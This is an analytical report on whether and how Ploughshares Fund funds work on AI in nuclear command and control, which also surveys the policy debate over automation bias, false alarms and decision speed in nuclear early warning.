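# Ploughshares Fund's grantmaking and advocacy on AI in nuclear command and control

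## Ploughshares and the possible uses of AI in nuclear command

Ploughshares Fund, now usually called Ploughshares, is a US public charity that raises money for work to reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It gives grants to research institutes, lobbying groups, journalists and artists, and runs its own fellowships and coalitions. Some of the organisations it supports now publish on artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which leaders detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to nuclear forces. How far Ploughshares itself has taken up the subject depends partly on how it spends its money and partly on what counts as AI in nuclear command.

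### How Ploughshares works

In 1981 Sally Lilienthal, a sculptor and philanthropist, invited the civic leader Lew Butler and the Nobel prize-winning physicist Owen Chamberlain to her living room in San Francisco to discuss how they could change the world. According to Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), Chamberlain said nuclear weapons were a far bigger problem than any other, and the group agreed to start a foundation. The number of nuclear weapons in the world has since fallen from more than 56,000 to about 12,000. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian institute that also works on military AI, is a different organization.

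Ploughshares pools gifts from individuals and foundations and regrants the money. In its latest annual report, *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025), the executive director, Samara Dun, compares the charity to "a smart mutual fund for peace and security" that backs long-standing organisations and takes some risks on new people and approaches. The largest donors that year, who gave $100,000 or more, included the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the Skoll Foundation and Longview.

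Ploughshares has a modest budget. In the year to June 2025 its income was $5,078,236, of which about $3.1 million came from donors and nearly all the rest from investments. It made grants of $2,819,923, down from about $4.1 million the year before, and a further $300,000 from the Cowles Fund, which its accounts list separately. Individual grants ranged from $2,000 to $190,000. Ploughshares spent almost $7.5 million in total, about $2.4 million more than its income, and drew an unusually large amount from its reserves while philanthropic support for the whole field was shrinking. This leaves little room for a new subject unless it replaces an old one or brings its own donor.

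Besides its grants, Ploughshares spent $2.56 million on what its accounts call programmatic activity, which includes building up the community of nuclear policy organisations through fellowships, coalitions and meetings. A search for its work on AI therefore has to cover the programmes as well as the grant list.

That list, Ploughshares' *Our Grantees*, sorts the grants into four portfolios: Core Support, Expanding Capacity, Urgent Challenges and Bold Experiments. Core support usually means money for an organisation's general work, which the recipient can divide among subjects. The portfolios are named for a purpose or a style of giving rather than a subject, so there is no AI portfolio to total, and a grant that touched on AI could be in any of the four.

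At the time of the 2025 annual report, Emma Belcher was president, based in Washington, and Dun ran the organisation from San Francisco. Gretchen Hund, a former director of the Center for Global Security at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, chaired the board. Its members included Scott Sagan, co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and J. Michael McQuade, who directs a programme on emerging technology at Harvard's Belfer Center.

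### A warning on its way through the system

NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order, two demands that are in tension. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026), a former Pentagon space policy adviser, follows a hypothetical Russian first strike through the American system and considers what AI might contribute at each point. The Federation of American Scientists, a Ploughshares grantee, published the study, but the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded it.

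An intercontinental attack may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact. Regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles may leave only a few. Hays gives these figures for the whole sequence and does not divide them among its steps. Because the steps share this time, every minute that officers spend working out whether a signal is real shortens the decision window, the time in which a leader can still respond before the missiles land.

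**Detection.** Infrared satellites would probably give the first sign of an attack by detecting the heat of the rocket motors. Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight. The United States requires confirmation from independent sensors of different kinds, so that a single fault is not mistaken for an attack. Computers have helped since the 1950s, when the first radar networks used them to filter and track returns. By the 1970s, warning satellites could automatically distinguish a missile plume from background clutter. Machine learning would extend this automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Ploughshares grantee, cites software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether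 it is likely to be a missile, and is intended to reduce false tracks.

**Assessment.** Human operators then interpret the sensor data, and officers hold a first threat conference. Many alarms should end at this step. In 1979 human error with a training tape at NORAD, the North American air defence command, produced a false warning of a Soviet attack. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, and the alarm went no further. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that in 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an incoming American missile attack. Agahi suggests that AI could help analysts at this stage by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles,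 combining the result with radar and intelligence data, and checking sensor readings for signs of a fault. She adds that software may detect a launch well and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

**Conferring.** If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president by secure link with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Participants follow a script to pass on the essential facts quickly and record decisions correctly. Hays sees two possible uses of AI here. It might improve warning data, which could settle doubts sooner and leave more time for more people to talk. Decision support software, which filters information or suggests options while a human makes the decision,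 might also model how the crisis could escalate and how the adversary would react to a given move, much like a war game in near real time.

Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment is always nearby. The president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, then chooses from prepared options. Strategic Command can also adapt the plans to the crisis, and AI could help with this, for example by working out more limited options as the situation changes. The United States deliberately does not disclose whether it would launch on confirmed warning of an attack, after the first detonations, or only once the attack was over. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much of the available time a president would feel obliged to use before deciding.

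**The order.** The command centre and Strategic Command turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it simultaneously by radio, satellite, and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must confirm it and act. Most of the weapons have electronic locks that open only to an authorised command. A president can recall bombers, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile after launch. At this stage, AI might detect jamming or a cyberattack on the networks and reroute messages faster than human operators could. It might also look for anomalies in the authentication of orders.

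In each of these uses, people still make the decision and turn the keys. That is far from a machine that launches weapons by itself, which Hays places in the highest of three risk levels. The lowest level covers maintenance scheduling, equipment monitoring and training simulators. The middle level includes software that sorts information for commanders, since the sorting shapes what they see, and automatic rerouting that accidentally cuts a decision-maker out of the conversation. The highest level also includes threat assessments from opaque models that drive a decision to launch on warning, and crisis advice that people under time pressure treat as authoritative. In both cases a person could formally give the order, but the distinction between supporting a decision and making one is arguably much less clear in the last ten minutes of a crisis than on paper.

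### What armed forces have adopted

As of January 2026, according to Hays, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of NC3. It has not ruled out using AI in the surrounding work. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use.

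Observers disagree, at least in tone, about how fast AI is entering nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear projects were still going ahead, and they cite NC3 cybersecurity as an example. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington advocacy group, described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as already "underway" in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026).

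Both descriptions can be accurate, because "nuclear systems" covers much more than the decision to launch. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the US Air Force wants a single AI interface to maintenance data for its ageing Minuteman III missiles. That data is now scattered across some 60 disconnected systems. The interface would be a use of AI in a nuclear weapons programme, but it has no bearing on who orders a launch.

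Early warning is closer to the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, invited companies to propose software that would fuse radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence into one current picture of space and missile threats. DIU's call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, allows at most five seconds between receiving data and displaying them. It also calls for confidence scores, visible reasoning, and output both as displays for human operators and as direct machine-to-machine feeds for automated command-and-control workflows. The call is evidence that the Pentagon wants such software for missile threats in general, but it does not establish that any such tool is in use in nuclear warning.

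Such tools could still reach NC3 without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command. The Pentagon rigorously certifies the core warning satellites to ensure they perform exactly as intended, even under attack. It is also deploying large networks of newer, cheaper sensors, some commercial, which may contribute to nuclear warning without that certification. Hays argues that the Pentagon is deploying these sensors faster than it is answering basic questions about how much weight commanders should give to data from uncertified sensors and how to guarantee the whole system's safety once AI helps combine the data. If he is right, an inventory of AI in "nuclear command" that counted only the certified core would miss the most likely way for AI to enter.

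No outsider can compile even that narrower inventory. The Pentagon classifies the directives for certifying NC3 systems, so the public cannot read the standard an AI component would have to meet or learn whether one has met it. Official information on alert levels is also classified, and the workings of modern weapon locks are not public. The available sources are mostly procurement notices, budget papers and commanders' statements, which contain more about intentions than about equipment.

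Even less is known about Russia and China. Hays expects both to build increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command systems and urges American planners to prepare for it, but this is a forecast. Su and colleagues describe the structure of NC3 as opaque across the nuclear-armed states, and the meaning of the term also varies between countries. In China it refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for planning, decision making and directing forces. Chinese and American officials could therefore give different but truthful answers about AI in NC3.

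Chinese specialists discuss the problem in print. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who warned in January 2025 that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled facilities such as nuclear control systems could raise doubts about their output in an emergency. His warning does not show what the Chinese armed forces have installed. Neither does China's public agreement with the United States in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, since a state can honour that promise and still use AI in its radars, its intelligence analysis and the software that briefs its leaders.

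## What the grants, programmes and events show

Ploughshares can support work on AI through earmarked grants, core support, or field building, meaning its own fellowships, coalitions and meetings. An earmarked AI grant should be easy to find because its stated purpose would name the subject. If a grantee pays for AI work out of core support, the funder's records may not mention it.

### Earmarked grants

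For the year to June 2025, Ploughshares published a list of 58 grants, each with a recipient, a purpose and an amount. None of the purposes mentions AI, automation or nuclear command. The amounts add up to $3,118,000. In its tax return for the same year, Ploughshares Fund (2026) reported grants of $3,119,923 to 46 organisations. The totals differ by only $1,923, so the list cannot be missing a substantial AI grant.

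Some grants have stated purposes too vague to rule out work on AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, received $50,000 and $40,000 towards policy dialogues on "key issues". Ten organisations received $10,000 each for projects by Ploughshares' Nuclear Futures fellows, and the list does not give the topics. These twelve grants total $190,000, or about 6% of the year's giving, and nothing in the list suggests that any of them funded an AI project.

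Ploughshares does earmark money for narrow research questions. In the same year it gave the RAND Corporation $80,000 to study the nuclear aspects of the war in Ukraine, and the think tank New America $30,000 to study why individuals resist warnings of nuclear catastrophe. Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) also describes a 2022 grant for Jamie Kwong, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, to study how another global problem, climate change, affects the American arsenal. Her case studies included a submarine base in Georgia and the alert status of land-based missiles. A similar grant for AI would have fitted this pattern, so its absence in 2025 probably reflects Ploughshares' priorities more than a rule about what it can fund.

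Ploughshares' grantee page listed 69 grants in December 2026, without amounts. AI does not appear in any of the stated purposes. About a dozen grants concern Iran or the wider Middle East, where the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February. The grant closest to the problem of faulty warning went to Middlebury College for videos and graphic stories about nuclear close calls. Another went to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group, for a pilot programme on the "convergent risks" of using tactical nuclear weapons. Either project could cover AI, but the descriptions do not require it.

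An older version of the page appears, from its entries, to cover the year to June 2024. Several of the grants it lists concern human decisions that AI might come to influence. Ploughshares paid two researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, Matt Korda and Mackenzie Knight, to study alternatives to the current American policy on who may order a launch. It paid Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment to research whether China might adopt a launch-under-attack posture, in which a country fires its missiles before incoming ones have destroyed them. It also supported unofficial talks and a tabletop exercise between American and Chinese participants on reducing nuclear risks.

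The stated subjects of the three projects are launch policy and diplomacy. The quality of warning software would matter to all three, and the researchers may well have discussed it. But if that made them AI grants, most work on nuclear crises would also qualify, and the category would no longer be useful.

The evidence for earlier years is thinner. The 2023 annual report lists most grantees without purposes or amounts, so the absence of AI from its list proves very little. Ploughshares has annual reports on its website going back to 2005, and its tax returns contain separate grant schedules. Establishing that it has never earmarked money for AI would require searching all of these. The grant lists show only that no stated purpose mentions AI in the year to June 2025, in the entries from around 2024, or on the page as it stood in December 2026.

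### How much core support goes to AI

Three of the groups that Ploughshares funds for general work publish on AI. The 2025 list includes $125,000 to the Arms Control Association, a Washington membership group, for research, public education, media work and advocacy on "pressing nuclear policy issues". The Federation of American Scientists received $90,000 for its analysis of the world's nuclear weapons, other research and media outreach. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which publishes a magazine and sets the Doomsday Clock, received $80,000 to develop its network of experts and reach a larger audience. The three grants add up to $295,000, a little over 9% of the year's total.

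How much of that money paid for work on AI? If *a*, *b* and *c* are the fractions that the three organisations spent on it, the answer is

$125,000*a* + $90,000*b* + $80,000*c*.

Each group could have spent anywhere from none to all of its grant on AI, so the total could be anywhere from zero to $295,000. If each had spent a tenth, the total would be $29,500, but nothing in the grant list makes a tenth more likely than a hundredth or a third.

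The true figure is surely well below the maximum, since all three groups do much other work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2024 Annual Report*, the Bulletin concentrates on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. An even split of Ploughshares' $80,000 would put about $26,700 into disruptive technologies, but that area includes biological research as well as AI, and much writing about AI has nothing to do with nuclear command. There is no evidence that the Bulletin splits its money evenly. Only the grantees' project budgets or staff records could narrow the range.

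Publication dates also give little indication of whether Ploughshares' money supported a particular piece. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) came out in June 2025, the last month of the financial year. The Arms Control Association published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), an article by Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, that September. A grantee may spend a grant over many months, so Ploughshares' money could have supported the later piece and not the earlier one. Ploughshares' list does not show who pays for the Association's work on AI.

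### Who can take credit for the work

One might argue that core support makes Ploughshares partly responsible for everything a grantee does, including AI work funded by another donor's earmarked grant, so the division of the money doesn't matter. A project needs an office, editors, accountants and a reputation that gets its authors a hearing in Congress. Project donors often rely on these without paying their full cost. Samara Dun, Ploughshares' executive director, makes a similar case for its whole approach, saying that it builds the field's capacity to seize opportunities as they arise. On this view, AI is one of them.

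The Federation of American Scientists is a good test because another donor's AI grant to it is on record. In September 2024, its *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, would fund an 18-month project. The Federation's report on AI in nuclear command followed nine months later. The 18 months would have run out around March 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published a further report on AI and nuclear risk. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Institute's money paid for much of this work.

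Ploughshares gave the Federation $90,000 in 2025, equal to 6% of the Institute's grant. Without that money, the AI project would very likely have gone ahead, perhaps with a little less administrative help. The Institute's grant may also have reduced the share of Ploughshares' money that went to AI, because a director who already has $1.5 million earmarked for AI and related risks has more reason to spend unrestricted funds on work that no other donor is paying for.

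Double counting is also a problem. In *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large grantmaking foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, credits its own support for the Federation's 2025 estimate of the world's nuclear arsenals. Ploughshares' grant to the Federation was for the same kind of analysis. Both funders can fairly say they contributed. But if every general donor took credit for all of a grantee's output, the same report would appear in several funders' totals, and adding those totals together would count it more than once.

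Ploughshares has a better claim through an earlier grant. Its older grantee page lists "additional support for the new Global Risk program" at the Federation, the programme that issued the June 2025 report on AI in nuclear command. If the money helped to set up the programme before the Future of Life Institute's grant arrived, Ploughshares contributed to what followed, though how much depends on whether the programme would have started anyway. Ploughshares did not state the amount or mention AI on that page, and the programme also covers other dangers. Ploughshares seems to have helped build a programme that went on to study AI, but the evidence does not show that it funded the AI reports.

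The argument hardly applies to some other grantees, because Ploughshares earmarked their grants for other work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published Agahi's 2026 article on AI in early warning. Its two grants on the December 2026 page are for a fellow's project on nuclear issues in everyday communities and for staff time on a coalition against a new arms race. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has called for safety reviews of AI in nuclear systems, had two grants on the older page, one for staff time on the same coalition and the other for a communications strategy on reducing nuclear dangers. In these entries, neither organisation received general support that it could have moved to AI.

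### What other funders pay for

The Future of Life Institute's single grant was almost half as large as Ploughshares' total grantmaking in the year to June 2025, but not all of it was for work on nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists listed biological engineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity among the project's subjects, alongside nuclear deterrence. Outsiders cannot work out the nuclear share of this grant or the AI share of Ploughshares' core support. Unlike that core support, however, the grant was given specifically for work on AI.

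Carnegie Corporation has also funded research on new technology and nuclear weapons, including Hays's study of AI in the American nuclear command system. In September 2025, it awarded the Federation a two-year grant under its call for proposals "Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Weapon Risks" (Carnegie Corporation of New York's grant database, *Federation of American Scientists*). The grant funds research on whether new technologies could reveal the position of nuclear launchers that rely on stealth or movement to survive. If they could, a country might lose confidence in its ability to strike back after an attack. This bears on nuclear stability but has little directly to do with the software a country uses to warn and advise its own leaders. Funding totals for "AI and nuclear risk" can easily combine both kinds of research.

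Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Ploughshares Fund* lists grants to Ploughshares from 2005 to 2016, none of them for AI. The last two supported N Square, a collaborative that Ploughshares hosted to bring people from technology, media and the arts into nuclear security. Ploughshares does not appear as a recipient under the call on emerging technologies, but it could still have had an informal role, such as advising on proposals, which a list of grants would not record.

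Longview, a philanthropic organisation that also works on nuclear risk, was one of Ploughshares' largest donors in 2025. Ploughshares' president, Emma Belcher, took part in Longview's summit on nuclear weapons philanthropy in October 2025. Ploughshares' donor list does not include the purpose of each gift, so Longview's support is not evidence that it funded AI work there.

### Fellowships, podcasts and events

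Ploughshares runs the Nuclear Futures Fellowship with Horizon 2045, a partner organisation that promotes long-term thinking about nuclear weapons. Fellows learn to build scenarios of the future and to look for links between nuclear weapons and other issues. None of the projects with a published description is about AI, although it would be an obvious subject for such a course.

The December 2026 grantee page lists the topics of seven fellowship projects. They include attacks on civilian nuclear facilities, the role of health professionals in nuclear abolition, a nuclear justice centre in Kiribati, and ways to keep countries that could build a bomb from doing so. Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows* (2026) also describes work by the first cohort on American strategy towards Iran, the legacy of nuclear testing in Fiji and the future of nuclear security. The last topic is broad enough to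 include AI. A third cohort of eight fellows began in August 2026.

Ploughshares started its podcast in 2019 as *Press the Button* and now calls it *NukeTalk*. Two of the more than a hundred surviving episode descriptions mention AI. The surviving descriptions date from 2019, from December 2020 to October 2021, and from February 2023 to September 2024.

The first is for an interview with Madeleine Albright, the former secretary of state, which NukeTalk (2019) dates to 17 December 2019. According to the description, she and Joe Cirincione, then Ploughshares' president, discussed how globalisation and technology worsen the dangers from nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, AI and automated weapons. The article that Ploughshares Fund published about the interview suggests that they said little about AI. It mentions AI in one sentence, in the writer's words rather than Albright's. The examples of technology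 it quotes from her are a Kenyan farmer who can pay her bills by phone and people who get their news from social media. She was mainly worried about nationalism and about the United States withdrawing from leadership.

The second mention came on 3 August 2021, when Ryan Dukeman, a Princeton doctoral student, talked about the politics of data and artificial intelligence, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast NukeTalk*. He appeared in "Early Warning", the podcast's news segment, which Ploughshares Fund's *Press the Button* describes as seven minutes long, roughly the time a president would have to authorise a launch during an attack. The episode's main interview was about the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

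Other episodes covered related problems. In January 2021 the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin discussed cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and in March a filmmaker described living through Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018. A September 2024 episode was titled "Command & Control", but its description is about the president's sole authority to order a launch. The 2023 and 2024 episodes, which Chartable also lists, are mostly about people and places that nuclear testing and weapons production have harmed. The descriptions are short, and a guest may have brought up AI without the producers noting it, but they are still a fair guide to what Ploughshares thought would attract listeners.

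Ploughshares' writing and public events show much the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Its Story Center, an online collection of articles and art, had published forty pieces in 2025 by the time of the annual report. Ploughshares describes about a dozen of them in the report, on subjects including pension funds, missile defence, Iran and papal statements on the bomb. None of those is about AI, but Ploughshares does not describe the rest there. None of the nine entries in Ploughshares' *Events*, which run from March 2023 to May 2026, mentions AI in its title, but titles such as "A Bold Future" reveal little about what the speakers discussed.

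Ploughshares' *Chain Reaction 2026* (2026) lists Iran and the nuclear order as the subject of the fundraising gathering in San Francisco on 9 June 2026. The panel consisted of three specialists on Iran, Israel and the Middle East. The choice was unsurprising during a war that involved two nuclear-armed states, but it suggests how a small organisation's attention can go to the immediate crisis.

Women Transforming Global Security, a network Ploughshares launched in September 2025 with Horizon 2045 and The Elders, a group of former political leaders, is the one of its own programmes that most clearly links AI and nuclear risk. Its members come from nuclear policy, climate science, technology, public health and human rights. They began with a two-day retreat in New York, and the network's team then reviewed the discussions to find areas where joint work could have an immediate effect. Ploughshares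 gives two examples: "strengthening norms around AI and nuclear risk" and bringing feminist principles into climate and security policy.

This goes further than the podcast mentions because it treats AI and nuclear risk as something for the network to work on together, but it is a single phrase in an account of a retreat, with no project, budget or date attached. The three mentions, from 2019, 2021 and 2025, are too few and too brief to establish a trend. The network launched nearly three months after the 2025 financial year closed, so that year's accounts cannot show what Ploughshares has since spent on the idea.

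## The arguments about automation, speed and misperception

Ploughshares' grantees published two articles that set out much of the case for concern about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan wrote about automation for the Arms Control Association, and the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin of Stanford wrote about misperception for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026. The arguments are the authors' own, not Ploughshares' position. Most of the objections to them come from writers published elsewhere.

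### Automation

Shanahan accepts that a human should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that person relies on information that other people and machines have already selected. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, intelligence networks and conventional weapons feed into them or could. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he considered the use of AI in neighbouring systems "all but certain".

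An error in one of those systems can pass into the next as an established fact. Suppose an analyst uses a language model for an assessment unrelated to nuclear weapons. Part of the text goes into a broader assessment, which is then used in nuclear planning, and by then nobody mentions the model. The officers who brief the president may not know that AI played any part, and in a crisis they may have no time to ask. The president still makes the decision but can no longer check the information behind it.

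The argument relies on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They may act on a wrong answer, or overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer a difficult question. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped declining to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it.

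The result matters for early warning because "we don't know yet" is sometimes the most useful thing an officer can report. But the experiments measured the harm from bad advice, not whether people do better or worse overall with a system that is usually right. They also did not test officers trained to question their sensors.

A recent military case is closer to the subject, though little is publicly known about it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes an intelligence report that circulated during the war with Iran and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Four anonymous sources said an analyst had used AI and misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' summary of the story, *Flawed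 AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one source said the incident had "almost started a war".

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says this appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That is too strong, since he also notes that CNN did not establish how the analyst used AI or how the mistake was found. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told him that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their data. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

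*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that leaders have little reason to delegate a launch. Politicians usually trust their own judgement, and autocrats are even less willing to share power. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have already picked, so armed forces gain little from automating their use. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions, although the most secret projects might never appear in such requests.

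This is a good answer to the fear that a government will let a machine order a launch, but Shanahan's argument does not depend on delegation. AI Frontiers adds that no leader would blindly follow AI advice against his own judgement. But if software has filtered the information he sees, he can follow his own judgement and still repeat the software's mistake.

Delegation is not quite unthinkable either. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) points to Perimeter, a Soviet system apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and contact with the General Staff was lost. As far as he knows, Russia still has it in service. Ford, who oversaw arms control at the State Department in 2020, also sees some logic in autonomous targeting once an all-out nuclear war has begun and the aim is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly.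 In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest another reason to automate, which is that it could make nuclear threats more effective. An opponent has more reason to believe a threat that no human can call off. A leader who doesn't trust the software's judgement at all might therefore still want automation for bargaining.

### Better warning and false alarms

AI might also prevent a mistaken launch. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI could recognise patterns in sensor data faster and more thoroughly than people can. She worries about false positives, where an alarm is raised but there is no attack.

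She gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when the Oko system malfunctioned and indicated five American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve many more, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested, so he did not report an attack. An officer working with mature software and years of good results would lack Petrov's second reason for doubt.

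How much would fewer false alarms help? In the following example, all the numbers are invented. On any given day the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10 million. The system detects 99% of attacks, and its daily chance of raising a false alarm is 1 in 100,000. Over 10 billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks, 990 of which would set off the alarm, and about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

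990 / (990 + 100,000) ≈ 1%.

If better software cut false alarms tenfold, the share of alarms that signal a real attack would rise only to 990 / (990 + 10,000), or about 9%. Detecting every real attack would barely help, because attacks are so rare that even a very good system produces mostly false alarms.

The example leaves out the political situation. An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same alarm is more credible, but a crisis may also produce more false alarms. Messmer points out that there is very little data from nuclear crises, so software trained on other data is more likely to misread a crisis.

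| Invented case | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| Quiet period, better software | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | about 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 50% |
| Crisis, better software | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 91% |
| Crisis, software misreads unusual activity | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |

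An officer in a crisis would not know which of the last three rows applied.

The example also has only one sensor, whereas the American warning system relies on several independent ones. Suppose that in the quiet period there is a second sensor with the same error rates, and its faults are independent of the first's. If both sound the alarm on the same day, the attack is real about 99.9% of the time. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second, the figure falls to about 9%. Independence matters far more here than a tenfold improvement in either sensor. Software that combines data from both could therefore do harm even if it made each more accurate, because a single fault in the software could affect both readings.

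Treating an alarm as yes-or-no is a simplification. Petrov took the number of missiles into account, and in 1979 officers stopped a false warning at the first conference. The example also doesn't show what a leader should do at a 9% or 50% chance of attack, which depends on how bad it would be to wait and be wrong.

### Speed

A leader's decision window is roughly *W* − *A* − *C*, where *W* is the time from warning to impact, *A* is the time officers need to assess the warning, and *C* is the time needed to connect the participants and transmit an order. If these were, for illustration, 20, 8 and 5 minutes, the leader would have 7 minutes to decide. If AI cut the assessment to 3 minutes, the leader would have 12. Messmer hopes AI will give leaders more time like this to decide and de-escalate.

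Ford thinks that AI could also improve how a president uses those minutes. He argues that critics should compare AI support with the hurried human process that exists now, not with an ideal one. As he understands that process, a president has almost no chance to change the prepared options in a few minutes, for example to spare certain targets. Good software could make such changes and estimate the civilian harm from each alternative. A large team of human experts might do better if it had days to work, but a president in a warning crisis won't have that team or that much time.

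The comparison is fair, but planners have time to examine a prepared option in peacetime. An option that software assembles in four minutes would reach the president with little human review, which is when automation bias would be most dangerous.

The argument that faster assessments leave more time to decide also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour. If assessments arrive in three minutes, commanders may come to expect a decision in five. An adversary who expects a faster response may keep its forces more ready to fire. Shanahan thinks the risks of significantly faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits, although he does not try to measure either.

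Conventional war gives some indication of how organisations use the time they save. Ford cites a report that an operator using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, can approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The armed forces apparently used the time saved to hit more targets, not to think longer about each. This pressure is weaker in nuclear command, which has less need to approve many strikes quickly. The pressure there comes from fear of losing the weapons before a decision is made.

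AI may also shorten *W*. AI Frontiers notes that boost-glide missiles use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, which could reduce the decision window to less than ten minutes. Countries with good warning satellites would probably lose less time, because they would still see the launch. They would mostly lose the minutes used to confirm the attack by radar and work out its target. That time matters because leaders under stress tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them.

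Ford worries more about speed in conventional war than in nuclear command itself. Software that optimises a conventional campaign might recommend destroying a command centre that also controls nuclear forces. The strike would have a purely conventional purpose, but the defender might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun and that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through error or misreading. People could catch the problem if the campaign moved slowly enough for them to follow, but a rule about who may order a nuclear launch would not prevent it.

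### Misperception

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI systems are dangerous enough. Human judgement about nuclear war already has serious blind spots, which AI could amplify. AI could also speed up the spiral in which each side reacts to the other, and overwhelm leaders with information when they have least time to sort it. The conclusion follows only if AI makes these human weaknesses worse.

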